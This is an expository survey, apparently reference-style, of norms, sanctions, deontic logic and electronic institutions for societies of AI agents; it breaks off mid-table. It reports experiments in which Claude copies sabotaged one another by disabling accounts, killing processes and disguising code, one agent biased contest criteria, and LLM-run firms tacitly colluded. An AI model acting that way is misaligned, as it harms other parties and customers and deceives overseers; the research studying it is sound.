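# Norms, institutions and governance structures for societies of AI agents

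## Norms, sanctions and institutions: the basic ideas

When many AI agents with different owners and goals share an environment, something has to determine which conduct is acceptable, who enforces the rules, who may use which resources and how the rules change. Human societies do this with customs, property, contracts, courts and legislatures. Computer scientists have worked on artificial counterparts since at least the early 1990s, and the subject has become more practical now that programs buy goods, write software and exchange messages for people who have never met.

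An *agent*, in this field, is a program that observes an environment, chooses actions and pursues a goal, usually on behalf of a person or organisation called its *principal*. A shopper, for example, is the principal of the program that buys her shoes. A *learning agent* gets its behaviour from reinforcement learning, a process of trial, error and reward. A pricing program might try a price, record the profit and shift towards the prices that earned more. A *language-model agent* makes its decisions using a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how such an agent runs. The model plans a step, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action (a search, a file edit, a payment), the result returns to the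 model as input, and the cycle repeats.

The difference matters for governance because a designer can give a language-model agent a rule in plain English, though the agent may not follow it, while a simple learning agent learns a rule only through rewards and penalties. The two kinds overlap, since developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models.

Agents with different owners already share environments. Reid and colleagues point to the open-source project OpenClaw, whose contributors send coding agents to work in parallel on one codebase, and to retailers' pricing programs that react to competitors' live prices many times a day. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week classified market among the company's office staff, agents represented both buyers and sellers. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* (2026) reports that 69 employees took part with $100 each.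 Moltbook, a social network for agents, displayed about 1.6 million registered agents five days after its launch, though *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) notes that the vast majority had never posted. But Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect their agents by design, and Mastercard's chief executive said purchases by agents were in their "early days", according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026).

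### Conventions, norms, sanctions and institutions

A *convention* is a shared way of acting that each agent prefers to follow as long as the others do. For example, when a phone call drops, the person who placed it rings back. The opposite custom would work just as well if both people knew it. Similarly, AI agents that exchange messages may all write the year first in a date simply because the others do.

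A *norm* is a shared standard of permitted, required or forbidden conduct, whose breach others can criticise or penalise. For example, people do not jump a queue, and an agent working on a shared codebase does not delete another agent's work without asking. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, take from the sociologist Gibbs a list of what the various types of norm involve: a collective judgement about what conduct ought to be, a collective expectation about what it will be, and particular reactions to conduct, including attempts to penalise it. The expectation alone would also fit a convention, but the judgement makes jumping a queue wrong as well as unexpected. A practice can be both a convention and a norm, and many conventions become norms once people start to resent departures from them.

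A *sanction* is a penalty or loss of standing that someone imposes for breaking a norm. For example, a library charges for a late book, and a marketplace lowers the rating of a selling agent that never delivered. A sanction is a *peer sanction* if the party harmed by the breach imposes it, and a *third-party sanction* if an unaffected agent does.

An *institution* is a lasting set of rules, roles and procedures that makes, interprets and enforces norms. A football league has a rulebook, referees, a disciplinary panel and a way of amending the rulebook. Similarly, an online marketplace for agents can register participants, hold payments until delivery and decide disputes. Roles matter because they outlast whoever fills them. A league can change referees, and a marketplace can replace the model that hears its disputes, without rewriting the duties of either role.

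### Coordination problems and cooperation problems

Rules meet two different needs, and a solution for one may not help with the other. In a *coordination problem*, the agents want compatible things and lack only a common rule. Drivers, for example, care little whether everyone keeps right or left, but they care a great deal that everyone picks the same side. Once the rule exists, nobody gains by breaking it alone, since a driver who switches sides meets oncoming traffic, so the rule has to be announced but needs hardly any policing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of two autonomous vehicles on one road, where a collision would harm each far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could benefit it.

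Agents can fail to coordinate even when they all mean well. Reid and colleagues describe firms whose agents exchange a form with a field labelled "deadline" but attach different meanings to the word. Each agent acts correctly on its own reading, and the job still goes wrong. Similar agents can fail too, because some coordination problems require agents to make different choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their separate lines of work the same name.

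In a *cooperation problem*, each agent gains by breaking a rule, but all of them lose if they all break it. Suppose, as Reid and colleagues do, that an organisation gives its agents a fixed daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent does its own task best by drawing freely, but if enough of them do, the pool runs out before the reset and every task stalls, including those of the agents that drew modestly. Announcing a rule ("take no more than your share") does not change these incentives.

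Real cases often mix the two problems. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means to coordinate. The agents flooded the system, and in one run 2.4 million requests produced 117 accepted jobs. Each agent had a reason to push ahead of the rest, but they also had no way to agree on turns, and we cannot tell from the run how many would have kept to a schedule if they had one.

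### The public goods game

Economists study the cooperation problem in a simple form called the public goods game. Each of four agents has 10 units and either puts them all into a common pot or keeps them. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides the result equally among all four, whether or not they contributed.

If all contribute, the pot holds 40, grows to 64 and pays each agent 16. Now let one agent keep its units. The pot holds 30, grows to 48 and pays everyone 12. The three contributors end with 12. The fourth, a *free rider* who takes the benefit without bearing the cost, ends with 12 plus its own 10, which is 22. The same comparison works for any number of contributors among the other three:

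| Other agents contributing | Payoff if this agent contributes | Payoff if it keeps its units | Gain from keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 22 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

An agent always gains 6 by keeping its 10 units, because each unit it puts in returns only 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4 units to it, a loss of 0.6. So an agent that cares only about its own total keeps its units whatever it expects the others to do. If all four do so, each ends with 10 instead of the 16 each would have had if all had contributed.

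More generally, with *n* agents, *e* units each and a multiplier *m*, the gain from keeping the units is *e*(1 − *m*/*n*). The problem exists whenever *m* lies between 1 and *n*, because each contribution then benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. Other things equal, cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups because the gain from keeping is larger. With eight agents and the same multiplier, it rises from 6 to 8.

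A fine above 6 removes the gain from free riding. At a fine of 7, the lone free rider ends with 15, one less than the 16 it would have had by contributing. This assumes that the enforcer catches every free rider and never fines a contributor. If it catches free riders with probability *p* and wrongly fines contributors with probability *q*, the fine *F* must satisfy (*p* − *q*)*F* > 6. An enforcer that catches half the free riders and makes no mistakes needs a fine above 12, or above 15 if it also fines one contributor in ten. When *p* equals *q*, no fine is large enough to deter free riding.

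Someone also has to catch and fine rule-breakers, which takes effort, and each agent would prefer to leave that work to another (second-order free riding). The arithmetic also does not apply to an agent whose choices do not respond to the fine. Reid and colleagues point out that an AI agent faces no real consequences for breaking an organisation's standards of conduct, and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not carry over to agents with transient identities. A fine matters only if it affects the agent's training, its continued access or its principal's finances.

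### Regimentation and enforcement

*Regimentation* makes a forbidden action, such as free riding, technically impossible, so no fine is needed. *Enforcement* leaves the action possible but detects and penalises it. *Regulated MAS* (MAS stands for multi-agent systems), by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, credits the distinction to Jones and Sergot, calls the second approach "regulation", and illustrates both with a bank. The bank's software can refuse every transaction that would overdraw an account, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, because it does not control the pen and chequebook.

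The rules that Walmart announced for shopping agents in October 2026 use both regimentation and sanctions, judging by MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026). Agents do not receive card details and cannot change a payment method, which is regimentation. They must also use only the information that their task requires. Walmart can hardly build that rule into its system, because it mostly cannot see what an agent does with a delivery address, so it threatens to block agents that break the rules. Blocking is a form of regimentation used here as a sanction.

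Regimentation is probably right for a payment limit, since refusing a payment does little harm and an overdraft may be hard to reverse. But it requires the designer to foresee the forbidden action and to control the medium in which it would occur, and it blocks justified exceptions along with abuses. Enforcement can take circumstances into account afterwards, but it requires monitoring, can be mistaken, and comes after the harm is done. Noriega and colleagues add that a constraint an agent cannot violate looks less like a norm than like a law of physics. Accordingly, Boella and colleagues define a normative multi-agent system so that agents can decide whether to follow the explicit norms.

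### Why aligned agents still need rules between them

*Alignment* is the effort to make an AI system act according to the intentions or values of the people it serves. The public goods game shows that aligning every agent would not be enough to prevent these problems. Suppose each of the four agents perfectly serves a principal who wants as many units as possible. Each agent then keeps its 10 units, so faithful service produces the bad outcome, and inspecting any single agent would reveal no defect. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes the general problem as a failure of composition, in which aligned individual systems can form problematic collectives.

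Whether it is sensible for an agent to contribute depends on what the others will do. An agent aligned with broader human values might contribute anyway, since decent principals want more than units. But if it contributes alone it ends with 4 units, and few principals would be pleased with that result. A rule backed by a sanction settles what the others will do.

Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting instructions on a shared software project. It told each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without mentioning the other two. The agents soon took one another for saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Across 120 runs per model, most of those with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those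 with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

This result can be read as a problem of individual conduct or of missing institutions. The sabotage was bad conduct by any standard, so better individual training ought to reduce it, and the figure for Mythos 5 suggests that newer models can do much better. But the three instructions remained incompatible even when the agents behaved well. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents improvised an institution by holding a performance contest between the languages. The losers gave up what their users had asked for, although no principal had agreed to the contest's terms. One agent had also looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The set-up was artificial, with copies of one company's model and no rule about who owned the program, so it is weak evidence of how often such fights occur. But it does show that the agents lacked anyone with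 recognised authority to choose the language.

A team of agents can also go wrong when its members share a single goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 business tasks that set profit against ethics. The teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics. On a lending task, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. In the software tasks, the agents divided the work in a way that left none of them keeping track of the ethical goal for the whole task. The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5, so its size depends on the model. Because the agents shared one goal, the experiment does not test what happens between agents with different owners. It supports the narrower point that a safety result for one agent does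 not carry over to a group. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that evaluators should therefore test the model together with the institution in which it acts.

### The parts of a governance system

A governance system for agents has to *make* rules, *spread* them and *enforce* them. In a marketplace, for example, the operator may write the rules in advance, or the agents may negotiate them. Norms may also emerge without any legislator, as Boella and colleagues stress. A newcomer has to learn a norm about delivery before it can follow it. It may read the norm in its instructions, copy what others do or learn from penalties. Enforcement includes finding out what happened, deciding whether it broke a rule and imposing the consequence.

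The system must also *allocate resources* by deciding who owns the goods, who may use the shared computing capacity and how much each may take. Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources apply here. Since no first set of rules will fit for long, the system also needs a procedure for *changing the rules*, which Noriega and colleagues treat as a further set of norms about how participants may add, amend or revoke norms. Who should hold that power is contested. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) insists that legitimate human authority must decide the collective's objectives, priorities and acceptable risks.

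The remaining job is to *link the system to human law*. A marketplace can suspend an agent but cannot imprison it, and a program without assets cannot pay damages. Noriega and colleagues compare a principal to a business owner whose accountant prepares a government filing. The owner answers to the government for its contents, unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. In their view, where agents merely represent people, the regulations apply to the people, who bear the consequences of what their agents do.

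## Writing rules for agents: social laws and the logic of obligation

The most direct way to govern a society of agents is to write the rules before any agent runs. Such a rule, called a *social law*, restricts the actions of all agents. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposes social laws as a compromise between two ways of running many robots in one building. In the first, a single programmer controls every robot, but must foresee all their interactions and revise the programs whenever a robot joins or leaves. In the second, separate programmers let their robots negotiate, or appeal to a central controller, whenever two are about to collide, which might happen at almost every step. A rule such as "keep to the right" prevents head-on collisions without a central programmer or any negotiation.

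### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz tested the idea on a square grid *n* cells wide, which might represent the aisles of a warehouse. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Robots receive destinations at unpredictable times. Two robots collide if they occupy the same cell.

Their Traffic Law 1 requires every robot to follow one fixed loop that snakes through the rows and visits every cell. The robots all move at the same speed, so none catches up with another. But the loop has *n*² cells, so a robot may need on the order of *n*² steps to reach its destination. On a grid 100 cells wide, a robot must travel 9,999 steps to reach the cell just behind it. The law works even for robots without sensors, but it leaves their programmers nothing to decide.

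Traffic Law 2 assumes that a robot can see the cells next to it. The law lays a coarse grid of one-way lanes over the grid of cells, with neighbouring lanes running in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it leaves the lanes for the block that contains its destination. Inside the block it follows a prescribed route, which includes a long wait so that other robots can clear the way.

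A robot that could reach its destination in *t* steps on an empty grid can now reach it in *t* + 2*n* + o(*n*) steps. The o(*n*) term covers delays that become negligible relative to *n* as the grid grows. The bound assumes that there are few robots compared with the grid's width. When *n* is 100, a 100-step trip takes about 300 steps, plus the smaller delays. Most of the extra time is the compulsory wait, during which the robot can switch off, so a long trip uses hardly more energy than it would on an empty grid. If robots can restart quickly after a stop, the designer can drop the wait. When the first move after a stop takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary move, the same trip takes roughly 150 steps. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that robots that accelerate well might be worth more than a sophisticated communication system.

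### Finding a useful law

Restrictions on agents should stop them from interfering with one another but still let each reach its goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz describe an agent by the states it can be in and the actions that move it between them. A social law lists, for each action, the states in which the agent may not take it. The designer also names some *focal states*, which agents may start from or want to reach. A law is *useful* if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is sure to take it to any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law.

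A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable, but it also removes actions that an agent may need for its own plan. This tension makes useful laws hard to find. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding one is *NP-complete*, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Their proof translates a standard logical puzzle, in which the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, into a problem about laws. The action "*x* is true" moves an agent forward only if the law forbids the action "*x* is false", so any law that lets the agent reach the end also solves the puzzle.

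When an agent has only a limited number of ways to leave each state, the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states if three more conditions hold: the number of focal states is fixed, the agent can travel between them through a predictable sequence of states, and that sequence is short. If any of these three conditions fails, the problem is NP-complete again. The problem is also tractable for an agent made of nearly separate parts, such as a robot's position and its arm, when only a few laws affect each part.

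These results are less discouraging given that a designer has to find the law only once, and that people can often see that a law is useful without a general method. For example, they can see why drivers should all keep right without simulating every driver's route. A more serious limitation is that the designer must know in advance what the agents can do. Where that is impossible, the agents may have to settle on conventions by trial and error.

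### Minimal laws and stable laws

A system may have several useful laws, some of which forbid more than they need to. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, call a useful law *minimal* if no other useful law allows everything it allows and more. In their example, several robots move around a ring of stations. If every robot always moves clockwise, no two collide and each can reach every station, but a robot going to the station just behind it has to travel almost all the way round.

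The minimal law for the ring has two rules. A robot may not stand still if the station directly behind it is occupied, and it may move backwards only if the two stations behind it are free. Moving clockwise is always legal, so every robot can still reach its destination, but it may also rest or reverse when this is safe. Robots need working sensors to follow this law. The always-clockwise law is *simpler*, in Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's sense, because a robot can follow it without telling one situation from another. They compare the choice to setting a rule on overtaking. Drivers who can see oncoming traffic can overtake safely, but at night with unreliable headlamps a complete ban may be better.

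Even deciding whether a designer can lift a single prohibition and keep the law useful is NP-hard. Lifting it for one agent may leave another unsure what it will face, so the designer has to work out whether the second agent can still plan under that uncertainty. The task is easy in the special case where each agent has a fixed plan to protect, because an algorithm can go through the plan step by step and forbid only the actions that would disrupt it.

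All these laws are designed for agents that obey them, which is reasonable for one company's warehouse robots but not for agents with different owners. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, asked which laws a self-interested agent would choose to follow. He assumed that agents are cautious and judge each action by its worst possible result. A law is *stable* if no agent can raise its guaranteed payoff by breaking the law while the others obey it, and if every action the law permits an agent guarantees that agent the same payoff.

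Such a law can be more stable than an instruction to do one particular thing. Tennenholtz imagines two investors who each choose among options A, B, C and D. Both do reasonably well if they stick to A and B. But an investor who knows the other will pick A can profit at the other's expense by choosing D, and one who knows the other will pick B can do the same by choosing C. The law "do not use C or D" leaves each investor unsure whether the other will choose A or B. Since D loses against B and C loses against A, a cautious investor obeys the law.

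Stable laws do not always exist, and finding them is NP-complete too. A stable law can still have a bad result. In the public goods game, a law that requires agents to contribute is unstable because agents gain more by free riding, and the only stable law requires everyone to keep their units. A large enough fine, imposed reliably enough, would make the duty to contribute stable. But a fine applies only after an agent has broken the law, and Shoham and Tennenholtz's model cannot represent that, because a forbidden action has no next state. A system with sanctions needs a way to describe actions that are forbidden but still possible.

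### Deontic logic and the contrary-to-duty paradox

*Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation and permission, provides such a description. The modern field goes back to a 1951 article by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In its notation, O*A* means "*A* is obligatory" and P*A* means "*A* is permitted". With ¬ for "not", O¬*A* means that *A* is prohibited. An action is permitted exactly when it is not prohibited, so P*A* means the same as ¬O¬*A*. These formulas do not describe whether *A* happens, so an agent can have a duty to stay within a quota and still exceed it.

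The best-known version, *standard deontic logic*, treats something as obligatory if it holds in every ideal situation, meaning one where all agents do everything they should. Two of its principles matter here. The first is that if *A* ought to be the case, and it ought to be that *A* leads to *B*, then *B* ought to be the case. The second is that no agent ought both to do something and not to do it.

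Now take an agent with a quota on a shared service. Let *E* stand for "the agent exceeds its quota" and *F* for "the agent pays a fine". Four statements describe its position:

1. The agent ought not to exceed the quota: O¬*E*.
2. It ought to be that, if the agent does not exceed the quota, it does not pay a fine: O(¬*E* → ¬*F*).
3. If the agent exceeds the quota, it ought to pay a fine: *E* → O*F*.
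4. The agent exceeds the quota: *E*.

In standard deontic logic, these four statements contradict each other, although nothing seems wrong with them and many organisations have similar rules. Statements 1 and 2 imply O¬*F*, so the agent ought not to pay. Statements 3 and 4 imply O*F*, so it ought to pay. Standard deontic logic rules out having both duties. This is a *contrary-to-duty paradox*, named after duties that apply when an agent has broken another duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm devised the pattern.

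Giving statements 2 and 3 the same form does not help. If statement 2 takes the form of statement 3, it becomes ¬*E* → O¬*F*. In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Since the agent exceeded its quota, the new version of statement 2 follows from statement 4 and adds nothing. If statement 3 instead takes the form of statement 2, it becomes O(*E* → *F*). This already follows from statement 1, because no agent exceeds its quota in an ideal situation, and it no longer implies that this agent, which has exceeded its quota, ought to pay.

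Any system with sanctions can run into this problem, because every sanction creates a duty or a consequence for agents that have already done wrong. A program that enforces the quota by standard deontic logic could not determine whether paying the fine was compliance or a second breach. It could even derive a duty to delete the whole database, because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. Dropping the ban on conflicting duties does not solve this, because under the other principle an agent that ought both to pay and not to pay would still have a duty to do everything.

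### Two repairs

Makinson and van der Torre's *input/output logic* treats norms as rules that take a situation as input and return duties as output. The norms are neither true nor false. In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre describe how the logic handles contrary-to-duty cases by taking the situation as settled and setting aside just enough rules to make the remaining duties consistent with it.

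The quota example has three rules: do not exceed the quota; if you do not exceed it, do not pay a fine; if you exceed it, pay a fine. When the input is that the agent has exceeded its quota, the first rule produces a duty that the agent can no longer meet, so the logic sets that rule aside. The second rule does not apply, so the only remaining duty is to pay the fine under the third rule. The first rule remains in the full set, so an enforcer can still use it to record the breach. When there are several ways to restore consistency, the designer has to rank the rules or accept only the duties that all the solutions share.

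*Defeasible* logics let a reasoner withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. The agent can presume that it ought not to pay a fine, then drop that conclusion when it learns it has exceeded the quota. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, built such a system for an assistant whose instructions change. Suppose a patient says, "Do not share my medical records," and later allows the assistant to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The permission creates an exception to the ban. If she gives the permission before the general ban, the ban cancels it. A narrow ban limits a broader permission whichever comes first. Olson and colleagues prove that their rules never class the same action as both permissible and impermissible.

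But their system uses norms only to block plans, so it treats an obligation as a permission. The duty to pay a fine would become permission to pay it, which is not enough for sanctions. Defeasible rules also have to distinguish an exception from a breach. A doctor permitted to exceed the quota in an emergency has done nothing wrong, but an agent fined for exceeding it has. If the rule about the fine overrode the quota, the fine would become a price for extra use. Input/output logic seems to suit sanctions better, and defeasible rules seem to suit instructions that people keep revising.

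### Rules that define the terms

An enforcer also has to know what counts as exceeding the quota, paying or owning something. *Constitutive rules* define this in the form "X counts as Y in context C", a formula from the philosopher John Searle. They create *institutional facts*, such as ownership, from physical facts, such as a fence. For example, a piece of paper counts as a five-euro note, and a signed message from a registered agent may count as a bid in an auction. An *electronic institution*, which is an institution built as software, needs many such rules.

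Boella and van der Torre compare two ways of protecting a fenced field. A legislator can forbid anyone to enter a fenced field, or can declare that a fenced field counts as property and forbid trespassing on property. Both produce the same violations, but the second is easier to change. To open fields beside a river, the legislator can declare that they do not count as property even when fenced, and leave every rule about property as it is. The drawback is an extra layer of rules to maintain.

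These authors also argue that "counts as" should not apply to a thing and itself. The relation links a physical fact, such as a fence, to a legal one, such as ownership, so it makes little sense to say that a fence counts as a fence. This is another reason they use input/output logic, which, unlike many logics, does not automatically accept "if *A*, then *A*".

A *normative multi-agent system* can include norms, breaches and constitutive rules. Boella and colleagues require that agents be free to decide whether to follow the norms, and that the system specify how and to what extent agents may change them. They added the second requirement because an earlier definition, by Jones and Carmo, gave agents no control over the norms. Traffic Law 2 meets neither requirement, since its robots cannot break the law or amend it.

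### How well language models reason about norms

Logicians wrote these systems for programs that follow formal rules exactly. Language-model agents usually receive their norms in ordinary language and may draw the wrong conclusions from them. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 640 short problems about obligation and permission. Each problem gave a premise, such as "You are not required to attend the meeting", and asked whether a conclusion such as "You are permitted not to attend the meeting" followed from it.

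GPT-4o did best, answering 84% of the problems correctly with only the instructions and 97% when the prompt also included one solved example of each pattern of reasoning. The other models scored between 70% and 83% without examples. GPT-4o scored 94% without examples on similar problems about what is certain or possible, so it had more trouble with obligation. Its score on the problems about norms was 94% when the statements agreed with common sense and 72% when they contradicted it, for example by denying that parents must care for their children. An agent may therefore reason less reliably about an unusual but valid rule than about a familiar one.

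The most striking failure was on the step from "you must" to "you may", which GPT-4o accepted in only 57% of cases when given no examples. Yet it always accepted the logically equivalent step from "you may not" to "it is not the case that you must". The test's wording may explain part of this, because it sometimes expressed permission as "you can choose to". Most people would deny that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". The test also leaves out contrary-to-duty cases, so the scores do not show whether a model would handle the quota and the fine correctly.

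In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested whether models can recognise norms in everyday scenes. They wrote six versions of a story for each of five norms, such as knocking before entering and not littering. In some versions a character followed the norm, with or without praise. In others a character broke it and got no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last version, a bystander also punished people who had failed to punish the offender. Five models answered eight questions about each of the 30 stories, and then about comic strips of the same stories.

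The models answered correctly 95% of the time for text and 84% for images. GPT-4o scored highest, with 98.75% and 92.5%. But across text and images together, median accuracy fell from 96% on stories about ordinary violations to 75% on stories in which someone punished people for failing to punish a violator. This weakness matters because that kind of punishment is one answer to second-order free riding. The norms were also familiar, and the models only had to recognise when other people broke them, so a model that scored well might still break the same norms itself.

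### Ordinary language or formal rules

Writing norms in ordinary language saves designers from translating every norm into logic. Chowdhury and colleagues regard that translation as a major obstacle to using formal methods outside simplified settings. Ordinary language also lets a rule cover cases its author did not foresee. For example, an agent can apply "do not use more than a fair share" to a service introduced after the rule, while a formal system would need a definition of a fair share for each service.

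Shoham and Tennenholtz could prove that robots obeying Traffic Law 2 never collide, but nobody can offer such a proof for a language model that reads "drive considerately". Even GPT-4o, at 98.75% accuracy, gets one answer in 80 wrong. An enforcer with that error rate could fine innocent agents, and each such fine weakens the incentive to comply.

Olson and colleagues try to keep some of both advantages by translating a person's statements into formal norms and then reasoning about them with fixed rules. The proof covers only the reasoning, so a mistranslated statement would lead to a consistent but wrong answer. Chowdhury and colleagues cite earlier work in which ChatGPT extracted obligations and prohibitions from contracts but sometimes invented details or lost nuances.

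A mixture of formal rules and ordinary language probably makes most sense for a shared service. The operator can write the quota and the fine as formal rules, since both are numbers that software can check, and leave "fair share" in ordinary language for a reviewer to interpret in unusual cases. When agents write their own laws as code, the agents themselves decide what to make exact.

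## Institutions built as software

An electronic institution applies formally written rules through a layer of software that handles every message agents send one another. *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) compares such an institution to an auction house, which limits what bidders can do and makes sure that a winning bid leads to a sale. The software layer does not depend on how an agent reaches its decisions, so the same rules would apply whether a bidder was a person, a short script or a program from a rival company.

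The designer first defines *roles*, such as buyer, seller and auctioneer, and the messages each role may send. Outside agents cannot take staff roles, so a bidder cannot also run the auction. Each activity is a *scene*, a conversation with a fixed script. The designer draws it as a graph whose nodes are stages of the conversation and whose arrows are the messages or time limits that lead from one stage to the next. *Transitions* link the scenes and determine which roles may move from one to another.

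Researchers in Barcelona wrote ISLANDER, a tool for drawing these rules, and AMELI, a program that runs them. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) explain in *AMELI* that the program can run any institution drawn in ISLANDER, so a fish auction and a job exchange could use the same software with different rulebooks. A formal rulebook also lets a designer look for faults before any agent joins. *Model Checking Electronic Institutions* (Huget, Esteva and colleagues, 2002) does this with model checking, a technique that searches a system's possible states for violations of a stated requirement.

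### A sale from entry to payment

In Esteva and colleagues' example market, an agent that wants to buy hake first goes to a meeting room, where a staff agent called the trade manager collects traders' requests. When enough traders want to trade hake, the manager opens a trading room for them, and each enters it as a buyer or a seller.

An auctioneer then offers the crate. Under the English auction rules that Arcos and colleagues describe, each bid must be higher than the last. One buyer bids €30 and a second bids €28. AMELI discards the second bid, so the auction stays at €30. It would also discard a bid from the seller, whose role does not include bidding. The second buyer then bids €32, nobody bids higher before the time limit, and the auctioneer declares the crate sold.

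The sale creates a duty to pay. Designers write such duties as rules that require a particular agent to send a particular message if agents have sent certain messages in certain scenes and have not sent certain others. AMELI records the buyer's duty as a list of the agent, the message it must send ("pay €32") and the scene in which it must send it. When the buyer sends the message, AMELI deletes the entry. The seller receives the money, and both agents can leave. Designers can also attach conditions to transitions, for example to keep a buyer with unpaid debts out of the next auction.

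### The limits of blocking

AMELI can block a message but cannot force an agent to send one. If a buyer wins and then goes silent, the record shows the debt but the seller goes unpaid. The auction house can avoid this by taking a deposit from each buyer and charging it directly, without the buyer's cooperation, although a deposit cannot make a seller deliver fresh fish.

Blocking also fails when a breach depends on what a message means. Software can check that the seller has filled in the catch date, but it cannot tell from the message whether the date is true. Language-model agents make such breaches harder to detect because they often communicate in free text, where a threat to a rival bidder might look like a polite enquiry.

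The layer also does not control what agents do outside the institution, and Arcos and colleagues write that an institution in principle disregards agreements and misconduct there. For example, two buyers could agree by phone not to bid against each other, and every message they then sent to the auction would be valid. An enforcer has to detect such breaches from other evidence, like suspicious patterns in the bids or reports from other agents, weighted by the reporting agents' reputations.

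### The governance graph

Two companion papers from 2026, both titled *Institutional AI*, adapt electronic institutions to language-model agents. In the first, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training and written policies cannot guarantee safe conduct from capable agents, so designers should also change the agents' environment to make obeying the rules each agent's best choice. They propose a *governance graph*, which defines who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how the system records and reviews evidence.

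In the second, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built such a graph for a market with two firms, each run by a language-model agent. A firm starts as Active and moves to Warning, then to Fined, when there are signs that the two firms have divided the market between them. If the coordination persists, the firm moves to Suspended and must stop production for a set time, such as five rounds. A fine takes 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, depending on its record, with a minimum of $200. Firms can also regain good standing, since warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm with two clean rounds in a row earns a credit that lowers its fine by one level.

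A public file, the *manifest*, lists every status a firm can have, the permitted moves between statuses, the penalties, and the ways a firm can regain its standing. Two programs apply it. The Oracle compares the firms' output with fixed thresholds and opens a case when it finds signs of collusion. It uses no language model, so a firm cannot escape a case through persuasion. The Controller carries out only the moves that the manifest allows, and records each case in a log that it can add to but not alter. This division of work loosely resembles the separation of powers, although the same team wrote both programs.

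Unlike AMELI, this software relies mainly on enforcement. A firm may choose any quantity it can produce, unless it is suspended.

### Two firms with a market to divide

In a *Cournot market*, firms choose how much to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. The experiment extended one by Lin and colleagues, whose setup shows why firms might collude. One firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. The price of each product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it on sale.

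When the firms compete, and neither can gain by changing its output alone, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If the firms divide the market instead, each makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other. The price rises to $70 and each firm earns $1,800, so collusion earns each firm about $356 more a round, at their customers' expense. They can arrange this without communicating, because each sees what the other produced.

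As in the public goods game, a fine deters only if its size times the probability of paying it exceeds the extra profit, here $356 a round. The lowest fine is 35% of $1,800, or $630, so it deters a firm that expects to pay it in at least 57% of rounds. A 100% fine deters a firm that expects to pay it in at least about 20% of rounds. These thresholds count only one round's extra profit. If the Oracle needs five rounds to build a case, the firm has already gained about $1,780, and the penalty must exceed that too.

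Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three small, fast models from 2025: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They formed three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, and ran each pair 15 times under each of three arrangements, for 90 runs per arrangement. They always prompted the agents to maximise their firm's long-run profit. The agents saw up to 30 past rounds of prices, output and profits and could keep notes, but they could not message each other.

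The first arrangement had no governance. In the second, the prompt included a written ban on colluding, dividing the market and restricting output. The third used the governance graph, and each prompt included a notice with both firms' current status, any fines and advice on regaining good standing.

Each run received a collusion score from 0 to 4, where 4 meant that the firms had completely divided the market. The score measured how far firms specialised in one product, and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive outcome.

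| Arrangement | Mean collusion score | Runs scoring 3 or 4 | Runs scoring 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
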